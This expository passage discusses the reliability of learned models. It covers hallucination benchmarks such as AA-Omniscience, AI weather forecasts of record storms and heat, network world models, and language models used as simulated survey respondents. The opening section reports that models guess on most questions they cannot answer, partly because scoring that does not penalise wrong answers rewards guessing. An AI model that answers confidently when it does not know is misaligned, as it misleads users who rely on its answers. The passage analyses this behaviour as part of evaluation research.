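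The generating loop always has a next token to offer, and a made-up year fits a sentence as well as the right one. The usual way of grading makes this worse. As Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, points out, a test that rewards right answers and doesn't penalize wrong ones gives models and their developers a reason to attempt every question. Its own test, AA-Omniscience, began with 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics. A right answer earns a point, a wrong answer loses one, and declining to answer scores zero. The firm also reports how often a model guesses when it doesn't know:

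guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + questions declined)

The firm calls this the hallucination rate. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 30 wrong and declines 10 has a guessing rate of 75%.

The table shows three models' results per 100 questions. The figures for the two older models come from The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, and those for Claude Fable 5.1 come from Artificial Analysis's September 2026 leaderboard. The sources give each model's accuracy and either its overall score or its guessing rate. The other numbers were calculated from these and are approximate because of rounding.

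| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Guessing rate | Share of answers given that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus (2025) | 36 | 31 | 33 | 49% | 54% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | 53 | 41 | 6 | 88% | 56% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) | 67 | 24 | 9 | 73% | 74% |

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on that leaderboard, yet it guessed on nearly three-quarters of the questions it couldn't answer. Users would still have been better off with it than with Claude 4.1 Opus, which guessed less but was wrong in almost half of the answers it gave. The guessing rate is therefore not enough by itself to judge a model. The lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, and a model that declined every question would score 0%.

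High guessing rates are some of the better evidence that models only simulate knowledge, since people who know a subject can often tell what they don't know about it. But the rates can change quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra guessed 51% of the time at its highest effort setting, down from 92% for its predecessor, while its accuracy rose slightly. If the new model had declined more questions at random, it would have lost many right answers too. It probably has some information about which of its answers are likely to be wrong, which is a modest form of knowing what it doesn't know, and its training made better use of that information.

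These figures are easy to misread. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra at first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, but the company later changed it, according to Fortune (2026). A figure that far from 51% must come from a different measure. Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced some of its questions in October 2026, so rates from before and after the change are not strictly comparable. Rankings of factual knowledge also often ignore guessing. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second to Claude Fable 5.2 on factual knowledge, but that ranking uses accuracy alone.

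When someone is deciding whether to trust a model's answer, whether anyone can check it usually matters more than whether the model really knows it. People can check a proof with Lean, a program with tests and a quotation against the original, provided they check the right thing. Where they can't check the answer, they need to know how often the model is right when it chooses to answer similar questions, and how often it admits that it doesn't know. An average over all subjects can hide large differences between them. For instance, someone who asks about a small conservative newspaper needs to know how often the model wrongly rejects reliable right-leaning outlets, because its overall agreement with experts would make it look more trustworthy on that question than it is.

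## How learned models perform where their data run out

Weather forecasts can be checked within days, so they are a good way to test how far a learned model can go beyond its data. If predictions about untried conditions need theory to justify them, learned models should fail on weather more extreme than any in their training data, and simulations should do better.

### From past weather to a forecast

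Like NeuralGCM, most learned weather models train on ERA5, the European weather center's reconstruction of past weather. Observations from stations, balloons and satellites leave large gaps, which the center fills with a physics simulation. The simulation makes a short forecast, the center adjusts it toward the newest observations, and the adjusted state becomes the starting point for the next forecast. The simulation's grid cells are about 31 km wide, and it uses parameterizations for anything smaller (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*).

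One line sums up what the network does:

x(t + Δt) = N(x(t))

Here x(t) is the state of the whole atmosphere at time t, N is the network, and Δt is a fixed step, often between 6 and 24 hours. Training adjusts the parameters of N until its output is close to the ERA5 state at t + Δt. With six-hour steps, the years from 1979 to 2015 supply about 54,000 examples.

To forecast further ahead, the program feeds the network's output back in as its next input. A ten-day forecast with six-hour steps takes forty passes, and any error in one pass carries over into the next. Most learned models also still need a starting state from a weather center, which uses a simulation to estimate it.

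Many meteorologists doubted that forecasting from past data alone could work. One estimate was that it would take about 10³⁰ years of records. Neural networks do it with about forty, so they must be using a method that needs less data than finding a past day that matches today.

### Hurricane forecasts

Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes a hurricane model that the company published in *Nature* that August. On storms from 2023 and 2024, the model's three-day forecasts of both track and strength were on average as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models. The company trained it on nearly 20 terabytes of global atmospheric data and records of almost 5,000 storms. It produces a 15-day forecast in less than a minute.

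This model predicts a storm's strength well with grid cells 28 km wide, although forecasters had thought this required very fine detail around the storm's core. A smaller version with 111-km cells also performs well. Google DeepMind says that why such coarse data are enough is an open research question.

The model has done well on live storms too. In 2025, it helped the US National Hurricane Center predict that Hurricane Melissa would strengthen rapidly and hit Jamaica. Michael Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, compared its forecasts with the center's official ones for the 2026 season up to September 6. The model predicted storms' paths more accurately, by up to 30% at five days, and their strength about as accurately. AFP (2026), in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, reports that the center ranks the model among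 its best tools.

Live forecasts are strong evidence of a model's skill because nobody can fit a model to storms that haven't happened yet, but they reveal little about how well it extrapolates. The 5,000 storms in the training data include many violent ones, so a new hurricane usually resembles something the model was trained on. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* that a hurricane's track depends mostly on large-scale winds that are not rare. A model could therefore predict a record storm's track without having learned anything about record storms.

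A storm's strength is harder for learned models to forecast than its path. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) compared FGN, the network design behind Google DeepMind's recent weather models, with the European center's ensemble simulation. An ensemble is a set of forecasts that start from slightly different states, and its spread indicates how uncertain the forecast is. For about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, FGN gave a higher probability to the places where the storm went than the simulation did. But FGN's peak winds were too weak, and the simulation's were closer to the reference data.

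The weak winds may come from the training data, since ERA5 also underestimates storm winds. FGN's storms were about as weak as ERA5's even though its developers had trained it further on a more detailed data set. FGN reproduced the relation between wind and pressure much better. Stronger storms have lower central pressure, and the rank correlation between wind and pressure was −0.83 in FGN's forecasts, compared with −0.88 in the reference data. Training had scored each variable at each location separately, so it did not directly reward getting this relation right.

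### Training without the strong storms

Sun and colleagues tested whether a network can learn about violent storms from milder ones. They used FourCastNet, an early learned weather model that takes relatively little compute to train. They removed a quarter of its training data, consisting of every sample in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa), a threshold that roughly corresponds to hurricanes of Category 3 and above. To check that any failure didn't simply come from having less data, they trained a control version that kept all the strong storms but left out a random quarter of the samples. They also trained two versions that each left out the strong storms from just one ocean.

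They trained each version five times from different random starting points and tested all 25 networks on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5.

| Removed from training | Forecasts of the strongest storms |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter, but no strong storms | About the same |
| Strong storms in all tropical oceans | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
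| Strong storms in the test storm's own ocean | Storms strengthened, many to well below 970 hPa |

The version trained without any strong storms seemed to have a ceiling on storm intensity. Its storms strengthened normally at first, then almost stopped strengthening near the 988 hPa limit. If a forecast began with a storm already stronger than that, the network weakened it. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, it predicted a Category 3 storm when a Category 5 was coming, and nothing in its output indicated that the forecast was unreliable.

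On ordinary weather, this version scored about as well as the others, so the usual global scores would not have revealed the problem.

The results were more encouraging when strong storms were missing from the training data for only one ocean. A network trained without strong Atlantic storms could still forecast one fairly well if its data included strong Pacific storms. Winter storms outside the tropics also reach very low pressures, but including them did not help. They draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, whereas hurricanes draw theirs from condensing water vapor. FourCastNet could generalize to a similar storm in a new place, but not from weak hurricanes to strong ones.

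The lack of strong storms in the training data seems to hurt FourCastNet's hurricane forecasts more than its failure to obey a basic physical balance. In a real hurricane, the pressure pulling air inward nearly balances the forces pushing it outward. Sun and colleagues found that FourCastNet violated this balance within about 200 km of the center even when trained on the full data, yet that version forecast strength far better than the one trained without strong storms. They suggest adding artificial strong storms from physics-based models to the training data.

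Researchers can also make such storms from real ones. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) used a weather model that let them calculate how small changes to the starting state affect the outcome. Small changes turned Hurricane Fiona (2022) into a storm with a path like Hurricane Sandy's and a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. It is uncertain whether the model is still accurate for storms this strong, so the result doesn't establish that one could really occur.

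FourCastNet is only one model, and newer ones are considerably better. Sun and colleagues expect the newer models to have the same limit because they learn in the same basic way, but this is still a prediction.

### Record heat

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) used record-breaking weather that occurred naturally. For each grid cell and month, they found the highest and lowest temperature and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. They then collected every case in 2020 that went beyond these values, including 162,751 heat records. A single heat wave contributes many of these records because it breaks them in many neighboring cells.

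Zhang and colleagues compared three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with the European center's high-resolution simulation. Over the whole year, the learned models mostly forecast temperature and wind better, but the simulation forecast record-breaking values better at nearly all lead times. The learned models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken. The researchers concluded that the models behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme values in their training data.

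Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that the comparison was unfair. All three learned models give a single forecast, and they were trained to minimize squared error or something similar, which pushes forecasts toward the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 34°C or 40°C, and the record is 38°C. A model trained this way would forecast the average, 37°C, and so would never predict a record, even if it had correctly learned that the chance of one is 50%. A single run of a simulation produces one of the possible outcomes, so it would predict a record about half the time.

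The European center's ensemble supports this objection. When Wessel and colleagues averaged its 50 simulations, the average predicted records much less accurately than the single high-resolution simulation. Averaging therefore hurts forecasts of records even when every forecast comes from a physics simulation. But averaging may not explain the whole gap. Zhang and colleagues had also compared the models on occasions when GraphCast and the simulation both predicted a record, and the simulation was still more accurate.

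Wessel and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing ensembles with ensembles. They tested two learned models from Google DeepMind, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, on the heat of 2022. One of their measures was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If a model gives a record a 30% chance and the record then occurs, the forecast scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49.

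| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score for heat records, three days ahead | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| European simulation | – | 39–45% |
| European simulation, statistically corrected | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% |

The ranges in the last column cover forecasts from 12 hours to five days ahead. Zhang and colleagues had expected learned ensembles to struggle with records about as much as single forecasts do, but the ensembles did better than the simulation on heat in 2022.

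The statistical correction is a set of six numbers for each location and lead time, fitted to the simulation's forecasts from 2018 and 2019. It removed most of the simulation's misses, so regular biases that data could fix caused many of them. It also overshot, and three days ahead the corrected ensemble predicted nearly 40% more records than occurred.

The ranking depends on which data are treated as the true temperature. Wessel and colleagues mainly used the European center's operational estimate of current conditions, which contains about 796,000 heat records for 2022. ERA5 contains about 623,000, and only 317,000 appear in both. The results against ERA5 were mixed, and the simulation scored better on records at some lead times. Both data sets come partly from a simulation, so the researchers also checked the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations. The learned models did better again,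 but by a smaller margin. About half of the station records were hotter than every forecast in the learned ensembles, compared with 62 to 63% for the simulation.

These results can be consistent with the hurricane experiment because a temperature that sets a local record is often not new to the network. On July 19, 2022, London was hotter than at the same hour on any July day in the local data from 1979 to 2017, but many other places in the training data are hotter than that every summer. FourCastNet could apply what it had learned about Pacific storms to the Atlantic, so a better network might well do the same with heat. The network trained without strong hurricanes had no comparable examples from anywhere. Wessel and colleagues studied only one year and one variable. They found that learned models are currently no worse than the simulation at forecasting record heat, but they don't rule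 out that the models have trouble beyond their training data.

### Weak competitors

Learned weather models have to compete with simulations that national and international centers have improved for decades, but learned models in other fields often face weaker competition. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning for fluid-related partial differential equations*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) audited studies that used machine learning to solve the equations of fluids. (This is the physicist Ammar Hakim, not the weather scientist cited for work on Hurricane Fiona.) Of 76 articles that claimed to beat a standard numerical method, 60 had compared the learned solver with a weak baseline.

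A fair comparison, in their view, requires that the two methods be equally accurate or take equally long, and that the standard method be an efficient one for that problem. The first condition matters because a simulation can always gain speed by giving up accuracy. In a two-dimensional flow, a grid with cells four times as wide has a sixteenth as many cells and can usually take steps four times as long, so it needs only about 1/64 of the work. If a learned solver is 100 times faster than the fine simulation but only as accurate as the coarse one, it is less than twice as fast as the coarse simulation.

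McGreivy and Hakim also found signs that researchers underreport negative results. A published claim that a learned solver is faster than a standard one is weak evidence until someone has checked which standard solver it was compared with, though their audit doesn't show that learned solvers are useless.

### Artificial disturbances

Even if a network wins a fair comparison, it may not have learned anything like the rules of the atmosphere. One test is to give it situations that never occur and see whether it responds as physics requires. Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, did this with Pangu-Weather. They started from an average season, which is smoother than the weather on any real day, and added one local disturbance. They expected the effects to appear across the globe immediately, since nothing in the training prevented that.

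The effects of a local change in the model's weather spread outward at realistic speeds. In one experiment, the researchers lowered the pressure in one region of the middle atmosphere but left the wind there unchanged, a mismatch that real weather quickly removes. Within an hour, air began to flow toward the low. Over the next five hours, the flow turned clockwise until it ran almost along the lines of equal pressure, as Earth's rotation should make it do in the Northern Hemisphere. In another experiment, a weak low over the tropical Atlantic faded, while one deeper than about 5 hPa grew into a hurricane. When the researchers removed all the moisture from the air, the hurricane died out. The model has no equation for the heat that condensing water releases, but it had evidently learned from its training data that hurricanes need moisture.

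Hakim and Masanam concluded that the model encodes realistic physics. The dry hurricane is good evidence for this, because no day in the training data had an atmosphere without water. But the researchers compared the model's responses with textbook behavior, not with simulations of the same experiments, so the agreement they found is mostly in the general pattern.

Much smaller disturbances give a different result. In the real atmosphere, a tiny error should grow very fast among thunderstorms, spread to larger scales, and make even the largest weather patterns unpredictable after about two weeks, which is often called the butterfly effect. In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), Selz and Craig ran six learned or hybrid models from slightly different starting states, with the usual uncertainty reduced to a thousandth of its size. They compared the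 runs with a simulation whose 2.5-km cells can represent large thunderclouds.

None of the six models reproduced the effect in a physically consistent way. In some, tiny differences grew no faster than large ones, as if the atmosphere could be predicted indefinitely with good enough measurements. In others, they grew fast, but only because of rounding noise in the computation, and some of these models gave different results on different types of processor. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports that four recent learned models pass errors on to larger scales but miss the rapid initial growth.

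This effect hardly changes today's forecasts, because the uncertainty in their starting states outweighs it. It would matter to a scientist who used such a model to find out how far ahead weather can be predicted at all.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained networks to run the weather backward, from today to yesterday. The networks made useful "forecasts" of the past up to 6.5 days back, compared with 9.1 days for forecasts of the future. Physical equations can't do this in practice because running them backward magnifies small errors. Running the coffee rule backward, for example, means dividing the temperature gap by 0.9 for each minute. If the thermometer reads half a degree too high after thirty minutes, the calculation gives a starting temperature of about 102°C when it was really 90°C. The equations of the atmosphere magnify errors in the same way, but much faster.

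They attribute this to training data that leave out the smallest and fastest motions. They tested the explanation on a well-known toy model of the atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Like the weather models, networks trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast well, could run backward, and showed no butterfly effect. Networks trained on every variable at every time step behaved more like the real equations, with errors that grew rapidly and backward runs that blew up, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

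Pangu-Weather showed a similar trade-off. The version with 24-hour steps had no butterfly effect and its forecasts stayed useful for 9.3 days, while the version with one-hour steps had something like the effect but its forecasts stayed useful for only 2 days. This comparison is harder to interpret because the one-hour version carries its own errors forward 24 times as often.

If the explanation is right, the model that forecasts best may not be the one most faithful to the physics. A network can learn how small motions usually affect large ones without learning how quickly the small motions make errors grow. The explanation would also account for why Pangu-Weather passed the tests with hurricanes but failed the test of the butterfly effect, since ERA5 contains large storms but not individual thunderclouds.

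### Orbits and board games

Nobody can write down the complete rule that a network trained on the atmosphere should have found, but in simpler systems researchers know the rule and can look for it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems. The network learned to predict the planets' positions very accurately, and the researchers then trained it a little further to predict the gravitational force on a planet.

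Newton's law gives this force as F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The network predicted the forces poorly, although it should have needed only a few examples to learn them if it had been using this law to predict orbits. When a program searched for a simple formula to describe the predicted forces, it found one that made no physical sense, and a different one for each sample of solar systems. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the network relied on shortcuts that worked for orbits but not for a new task.

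An orbit around one dominant star is nearly an ellipse, and Johannes Kepler described the orbits of planets accurately decades before Newton explained them. A network could predict such orbits from their shape and timing without representing any force. So the experiment shows that a network can predict orbits accurately without Newton's law, but it doesn't show that the network learned no rule at all.

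The best-known evidence that networks recover hidden structure comes from Othello, a board game in which a move flips lines of the opponent's discs. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) trained a network on lists of moves, such as "E3, D3", without giving it the board or the rules. It learned to make legal moves almost every time. The researchers also trained small classifiers to read the contents of each square from the network's internal activity. The classifiers were right about 98% of the time.

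They also changed that activity so that it represented a different color on one square. The network's next moves fitted the altered board, even when no real game could have led to it. This matters because a classifier can find information that the network never uses. In another test, they removed from the training data every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, nearly a quarter of all possible games. The network still played legally in those games.

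Later work complicated the result. Li and colleagues had needed fairly complex classifiers to identify discs as black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that very simple ones work if they identify discs as "mine" or "yours", meaning those of the player about to move or those of the opponent. Researchers can therefore miss a structure by looking for it in the wrong form, which is also a possible reply to the orbit experiment. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) reports that such a network seems to work out the board by combining many narrow rules about particular squares, where a person would use one general rule for flipping discs.

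Vafa and colleagues also tested Othello networks. When they trained a network further to reconstruct the board, it often got discs wrong but produced a board with the right legal moves. This suggests that the network had mainly kept what it needed to predict the next move. The orbit and Othello results are therefore more alike than they first appear. The Othello network learned most of the board because predicting legal moves requires it, while predicting an elliptical orbit doesn't require knowing the force.

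As in the particle physics tests, the researchers in all these studies knew what they were looking for. Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, call this verifying a concept, as opposed to discovering one that nobody had in mind. A scientist would need to make that kind of discovery in a network that forecasts hurricanes well for reasons nobody can explain.

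### What would settle the dispute

The claim that theory deserves extra trust in untried conditions holds only in some cases. It fits the hurricane experiment, in which the network's training data included no comparable storm from anywhere in the world, and the cloud network that failed at 4 degrees of warming. It does not fit every event called unprecedented, since learned ensembles beat a theory-based simulation on local heat records. Berens, Cranmer and colleagues (2023) warn in *AI for Science* that a changing climate can invalidate the assumptions of either type of model, including written rules such as a formula for how temperature affects plant growth.

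The label "simulation" or "AI" predicts rather little here, as the opposing view holds. The contents of the training data explain more of the results, including the weak winds, the transfer between oceans and perhaps the missing butterfly effect. But this doesn't show that fitted rules and theory are interchangeable, because researchers propose to make up for storms missing from the training data by simulating more of them with physics-based models.

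Pangu-Weather's response to air without moisture also makes it too strong to say that learned models only match patterns. But the orbit results show that accurate forecasts are not enough to conclude that a network has found the underlying law.

A matched experiment would settle more than either side's current evidence. Sun and colleagues removed strong storms from a network's training data but did not retune a simulation without them. People have tuned simulations' cloud formulas using records that include such storms. Researchers could retune a simulation using only weak storms, retrain a recent model such as WeatherNext 2 on the same storms, and have both forecast the same Category 5 hurricanes. If only the simulation's storms reached full strength, its theory would explain the difference. If both forecasts fell short, that would suggest the simulation's ability to forecast strong storms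 depends more on tuning than its defenders assume.

Real data contain few such storms, so a second version could use an artificial climate, where researchers would know the true rule and could produce as many extreme events as they needed. Wessel and colleagues suggest using large sets of climate simulations to test whether learned models can forecast events that have never been observed. For the orbits, the equivalent would be adding a second star to the solar system. Newton's law would still give the right paths, but a network that had learned only ellipses would get them wrong.

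## Language models as stand-ins for people in research

Physicists can add a second star to a simulated solar system and still calculate the correct orbits from known laws. Social scientists have no comparable law for how people vote, shop or trust strangers, so their simulations have often relied on guesses about behavior. Some now give a language model a description of a person, ask it the questions they would have asked that person, and treat the answers as data. They openly use the model as a scientific simulation with people as its target system, so they can validate it by comparing its answers with those of real people.

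With an older agent-based model such as Schelling's, anyone can read the rule, change how many similar neighbors people want, and see how the outcome changes. Lin (2025), in *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators*, points out that hand-written rules make the assumptions transparent but limit how complex the behavior can be. A simulated person run by a language model can argue with a landlord or pass on a rumor, which would be very hard to write rules for, but nobody can read the rule behind what it does. A simulation in which many of these agents interact is called a generative agent-based model.

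### Silicon samples

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, introduced the survey version of the method and called it silicon sampling. They wrote a short first-person backstory for each respondent in American election surveys, based on the person's race, gender, age, party, ideology and other attributes. Given each backstory, GPT-3 completed a sentence such as "In 2016, I voted for", and the researchers compared its choice with the person's actual answer.

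Using real respondents' backstories also corrects for the fact that internet text doesn't represent everyone equally. The share of people who vote for a candidate is

P(vote) = Σ P(vote | backstory) × P(backstory)

Suppose a model gives people with Republican backstories a 90% chance of voting Republican and people with Democratic ones a 10% chance, but 70% of the people in its training text are Democrats. Without a correction, it would put the Republican vote at 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 34%. If a survey shows that the parties are equally large, researchers can supply equal numbers of Republican and Democratic backstories and get 50%. This correction works only if the model's 90% and 10% estimates are right.

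The table shows how often GPT-3's choice matched the respondent's.

| Respondents | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 85% | 87% | 89% |
| Strong partisans | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Weak partisans | 74% | 74% | 82% |
| Independents | 59% | 62% | 53% |

The backstories included the respondent's party, which makes the overall figures less impressive. Among independents, GPT-3 did only slightly better than chance, though Argyle and colleagues note that political scientists also find this group hard to predict. GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so the 2020 election tested its ability to extrapolate. For that election, GPT-3 matched more individual votes than in earlier years but put Donald Trump's share at 47%, compared with 41% in the survey.

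Argyle and colleagues claimed only that silicon samples can match groups, not individuals. One of their silicon studies cost $29, and they suggested using such samples to try out questions and find promising hypotheses before paying for a study with people.

### Simulating particular people

In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tried to simulate specific individuals. An AI interviewer talked with each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours about their lives and opinions. The researchers then gave a language model each person's full transcript and told it to answer as that person.

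On 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the simulations gave the same answer as the person they simulated 69% of the time. When the participants took the survey again two weeks later, they repeated 81% of their own answers, so Park and colleagues divided the first figure by the second to get a normalized accuracy of 0.85.

The adjustment is reasonable, since an answer that someone changes within two weeks is hard to predict. But random guessing would already reach a normalized accuracy of 0.33, by getting 27% of the answers right, and simulations that knew only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology reached 0.71. At 0.85, the simulations based on interviews closed about half of the remaining gap to the person's own consistency.

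A test on new questions was much less favorable. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) published the answers of more than 2,000 people to over 500 questions, so that researchers could build "digital twins", language models that answer as a particular person. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compared the responses of participants from that dataset with their twins' on 164 outcomes across 19 new studies.

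| Source of the answers | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4.1, told nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4.1, given 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4.1, given the answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average distance between the person's answer and the twin's, as a share of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 0.83. By this measure, adding hundreds of answers about a person to the demographic facts barely improved accuracy.

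They did improve the correlation, which measures whether twins differ from one another in the same way as the people do. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. Twins built from demographics might both produce ratings of 3. Fuller twins might produce 3 and 5, which are each still one point off but put the two people in the right order. Even so, a correlation of 0.20 is weak. Park and colleagues reported much higher correlations, but they calculated them across the questions each person answered. A model that predicted the national average on every question for everyone could do well on that measure, because people tend to agree more with some statements than with others.

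Park and colleagues have since repeated their tests with Claude Opus 5.5. Given a person's interview and survey answers, the model matched that person's responses on the General Social Survey 73% of the time, compared with 61% when given only demographics. Simulations using the interview and survey answers also agreed with the real person more often than with a generic simulation given no information about them, while those using only demographics agreed more often with the generic simulation. So the simulations can capture individual differences, at least on this survey.

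The type of question probably explains part of the disagreement with Peng and colleagues. The interviews contain the answers to about one in ten of the survey questions and some basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten more. Peng and colleagues asked about unfamiliar matters such as hiring algorithms and particular news articles. They also tried newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and none did much better.

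### What simulated people do

Researchers often want to know how people act as well as what they say in surveys. Park and colleagues also had participants play five economic games for real money. In one, a player decides how to divide a sum with someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude's simulations missed the participants' choices by 0.27 to 0.29 on average, and more information about a person did not reduce the error. Predicting the average choice for everyone would have missed by 0.28. The simulated players too often chose whatever earned the most money. Park and colleagues suspect that interviews reveal people's values without showing how they behave when money is at stake.

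A language model's simulated people may not behave as the model predicts. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025) used a game in which a player receives $10 and decides how much to send to a stranger. The amount sent is tripled, and the stranger decides how much to return. The researchers asked three models how various traits affect the amount people send, then had the models play 50 characters.

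All three models correctly predicted how their more and less open-minded characters would rank, but the simulated ranking by education was weakly or moderately opposite to the prediction. When the models had to predict dollar amounts, they were off by more than 50 percentage points on the share of the variation that openness would explain. Telling a model to assume a different pattern tended to make its behavior less consistent with the stated belief. A researcher could not reliably discover these models' rule by asking or change it by giving instructions, whereas each square in Schelling's program follows exactly the preference that the modeler wrote down. All three models are weak by current standards, so newer ones may be more consistent.

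Groups of simulated people tend to be too agreeable. In *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, Bian, Han and colleagues (2025) had eight models invent characters and chat in groups. The chats were more positive and repetitive than human ones, and the first topic dominated what followed, so that if one character mentioned a park, everyone went on talking about picnics.

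The invented populations were also unrealistic. Farm workers and people in elementary occupations, such as cleaners, make up 40% of the world's workforce but at most 6.4% of the characters. Professionals make up 10% of the workforce and between 27% and 62% of the characters. Books have a similar bias, with professionals accounting for 52% of the occupations they mention. Bian and colleagues also found that data sets used in post-training favor positive, repetitive answers. A simulation of how a town would react to a factory closing could therefore leave out many of the factory workers and make the other residents' reactions too positive.

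### Threats to validity

A model may reproduce a famous result because its training data included descriptions of that result. Peng and colleagues tested the default effect, people's tendency to keep whichever option is already selected. The twins showed a strong effect in a classic version of the experiment but none in a new version. If the researchers had used only the classic version, they might have concluded that the twins behave like people.

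The same problem affects simulated societies. In one study, language models playing a naming game with one another settled on shared names, apparently without anyone planning it. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argued that the models may have recognized a well-known coordination game and reproduced its usual outcome. The original researchers answered in a *Reply* (2025) that contamination can spoil some experiments but doesn't rule out studying real group dynamics, and pointed to further results of their own, including biases that arose only in the group. That is a fair answer for the game they studied, but models seem to recognize experiments often. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) reports that six models, given only the instructions from 576 simulation studies, identified the purpose in 65% of cases. Psychologists often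 hide a study's purpose from human participants because people behave differently when they know it.

Results can also depend on details that should not matter. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had models play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Every character was described as a strategic player trying to maximize its payoff. Changing only the format of that description changed GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points. The same change moved another model's rate by only one point, so researchers can't assume that a check on one model applies to another. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) lists other choices researchers make, including the randomness setting,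 the amount of demographic detail and the way the model picks a point on the answer scale. A researcher who tries enough combinations may find one that gives the expected result.

Simulated answers also vary less than people's. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the twins' answers varied less on 154 of the 164 outcomes. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) gives an extreme example. A model could state correctly that 70% of answers should be A and 30% B, but when asked for one answer at a time, it gave A all 200 times. Asking a model for the whole distribution may therefore work better than adding up the answers of simulated individuals.

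Too little variation in simulated answers makes experimental effects look larger, because researchers usually divide the difference between two groups by the spread of individual answers. If the difference is 0.2 points and the spread is 1 point, the effect size is 0.2. Halving the spread alone doubles it to 0.4. In Park and colleagues' five experiments, simulations based on interviews and surveys exaggerated effect sizes by a median factor of 4.9.

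This would badly mislead someone planning a study, because the number of participants needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size. A study that needs 1,000 people would appear to need about 42. The simulations were much better at ranking the effects by size, with a correlation of 0.92 across the five experiments. *Position* (2025), a paper that favors the method, cites a test across 70 experiments in which the average effects that GPT-4 predicted had a correlation of 0.91 with the real ones, after adjustment for measurement error.

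### Validation and exploration

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, argue that language models worsen the old problem of validating agent-based models. Social scientists' main complaints about these models were that the simulated people were too simple and that modelers rarely checked the results against data. Language models seem to solve the first problem, but more lifelike conversation is no evidence that a simulated society works like a real one. Even a match with a real pattern doesn't establish why the pattern occurs, because different individual rules can produce the same overall pattern. Generative models also lose the simplicity that was an advantage of older models, without gaining the close connection to data that makes a statistical model credible.

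Larooij and Törnberg propose three minimum requirements for checking a simulation. The check has to test what the simulation is meant to explain or predict, it has to use evidence from people, and the result has to hold up over repeated runs. In a simulation of how a social network's algorithm spreads posts, for example, the simulated users have to share posts as real users do, not just write posts that sound human. Of the 35 studies Larooij and Törnberg reviewed, 15 relied entirely on subjective judgments, such as whether the behavior seemed believable. Some asked a language model to make the judgment.

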